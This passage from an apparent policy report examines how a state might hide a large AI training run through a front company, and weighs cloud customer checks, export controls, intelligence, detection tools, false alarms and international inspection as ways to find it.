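If F rents its chips, its supplier knows how many it uses, for how long and who pays the bill. This information is excellent evidence of a large training run. But the supplier relies mostly on documents from F to establish the customer's identity.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration ended. Export controls have since served part of the proposal's purpose. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes guidance that supplying chips to cloud companies might require a licence if the chips would train models for parties headquartered in China. The rule of November 2026 goes further by requiring exporters to ask how foreign data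 centres screen their customers.

Such checks depend on what the law requires a supplier to look for. Morales, in *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, reports on an Indonesian company that rented Nvidia chips to a Chinese developer. An executive said that all foreign customers, American or Chinese, go through the same regulation, and that the company supports those that pass. The supplier knew who its customer was and had no reason to refuse. The same rental would now be about seven times the American threshold for a licence.

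F poses a different problem because its supplier would have to find out who F is working for. The supplier could require F to name the model's recipient and accept an audit. A false answer would then be a breach of contract and perhaps fraud, which gives F's directors a personal reason to tell the truth. The drawback is that honest customers would also have to reveal who they work for to a supplier that may be their competitor. If M's state lends F its own data centre, there is no outside supplier to impose these terms.

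Intelligence agencies have the best chance of closing these gaps, because they can intercept messages and recruit people who know about the decisions. Biopreparat's defectors showed how much one senior source can reveal. But Baker and colleagues warn that outsiders have difficulty verifying intelligence agencies' claims. An agency that knew M was behind F might have to choose between proving it and protecting its source. Its evidence could be strong enough to justify refusing F more chips but still fall short of the legal tests for state control.

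### Which tools exist

| Tool | Readiness in late 2026 | Can it find the run? | Can it find the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | In use | Often, for tens of thousands of chips | It names the buyer but not the backer |
| Satellite images and permits | In use | Usually above 10 megawatts, if nobody hides the site | No |
| Chip location software | Nvidia's is in use; a legal duty is only proposed | It can show where connected chips are | No |
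| Fast power meters | Research stage | At a known site | No |
| Network gateway | Designed | At a known site | No |
| Cloud customer checks | In use, partly through US export rules | Yes, for rented chips | Only if the customer tells the truth |
| Whistleblower programmes | In use in other fields; partial legal cover for AI staff | Yes | Only if staff know |
| Intelligence | In use | Yes | Sometimes |

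Opinions differ on how soon the unfinished tools could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that all sides could check. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they survey need years of research, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. Baker and colleagues expect people to get around the technical layers of their six-layer system until research makes substantial progress.

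Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the Plan A estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

### Secrets, false alarms and the missing inspectors

Companies object that inspectors could steal their models and training methods, and armed forces fear the same for their plans. The proposed tools partly answer this objection, since fingerprints and power readings reveal much less than code does. Baker and colleagues would also limit checks to very large amounts of computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. A defence ministry may still refuse, because a rival can learn something even from the number of chips in a military data centre. If the treaty exempts military sites, M will put F's chips in one to avoid inspection.

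False accusations are likely because legitimate data centres vastly outnumber those hosting undeclared runs. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres and one contains M's run. A test that detects an undeclared run 95 per cent of the time and wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate sites would flag about 20 legitimate sites and probably M's, so any one flagged site would probably be legitimate. If a second, unrelated test with the same error rates flagged the same site, the chance that it contained M's run would rise to about 70 per cent. This is the best argument for using several independent tests, but they may be less independent than they look, because a state that controls F's building, its staff and the local power company can interfere with many of them at once.

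No international body has the right to inspect a data centre for banned training, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run an inspection system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that international nuclear inspectors check the sites that states declare and rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, though every tip would come from a government with its own interests.

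For now, inspectors come from national agencies and need an invitation, as American officials did when they visited Megaspeed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) casts doubt on how well the United States can audit chips in China, where it has little leverage. Under Plan A, American and Chinese auditors would inspect each other's data centres, and other countries would join later. M could still hire an F in a country that had not joined, where neither side's auditors would have a right to enter the data centre.
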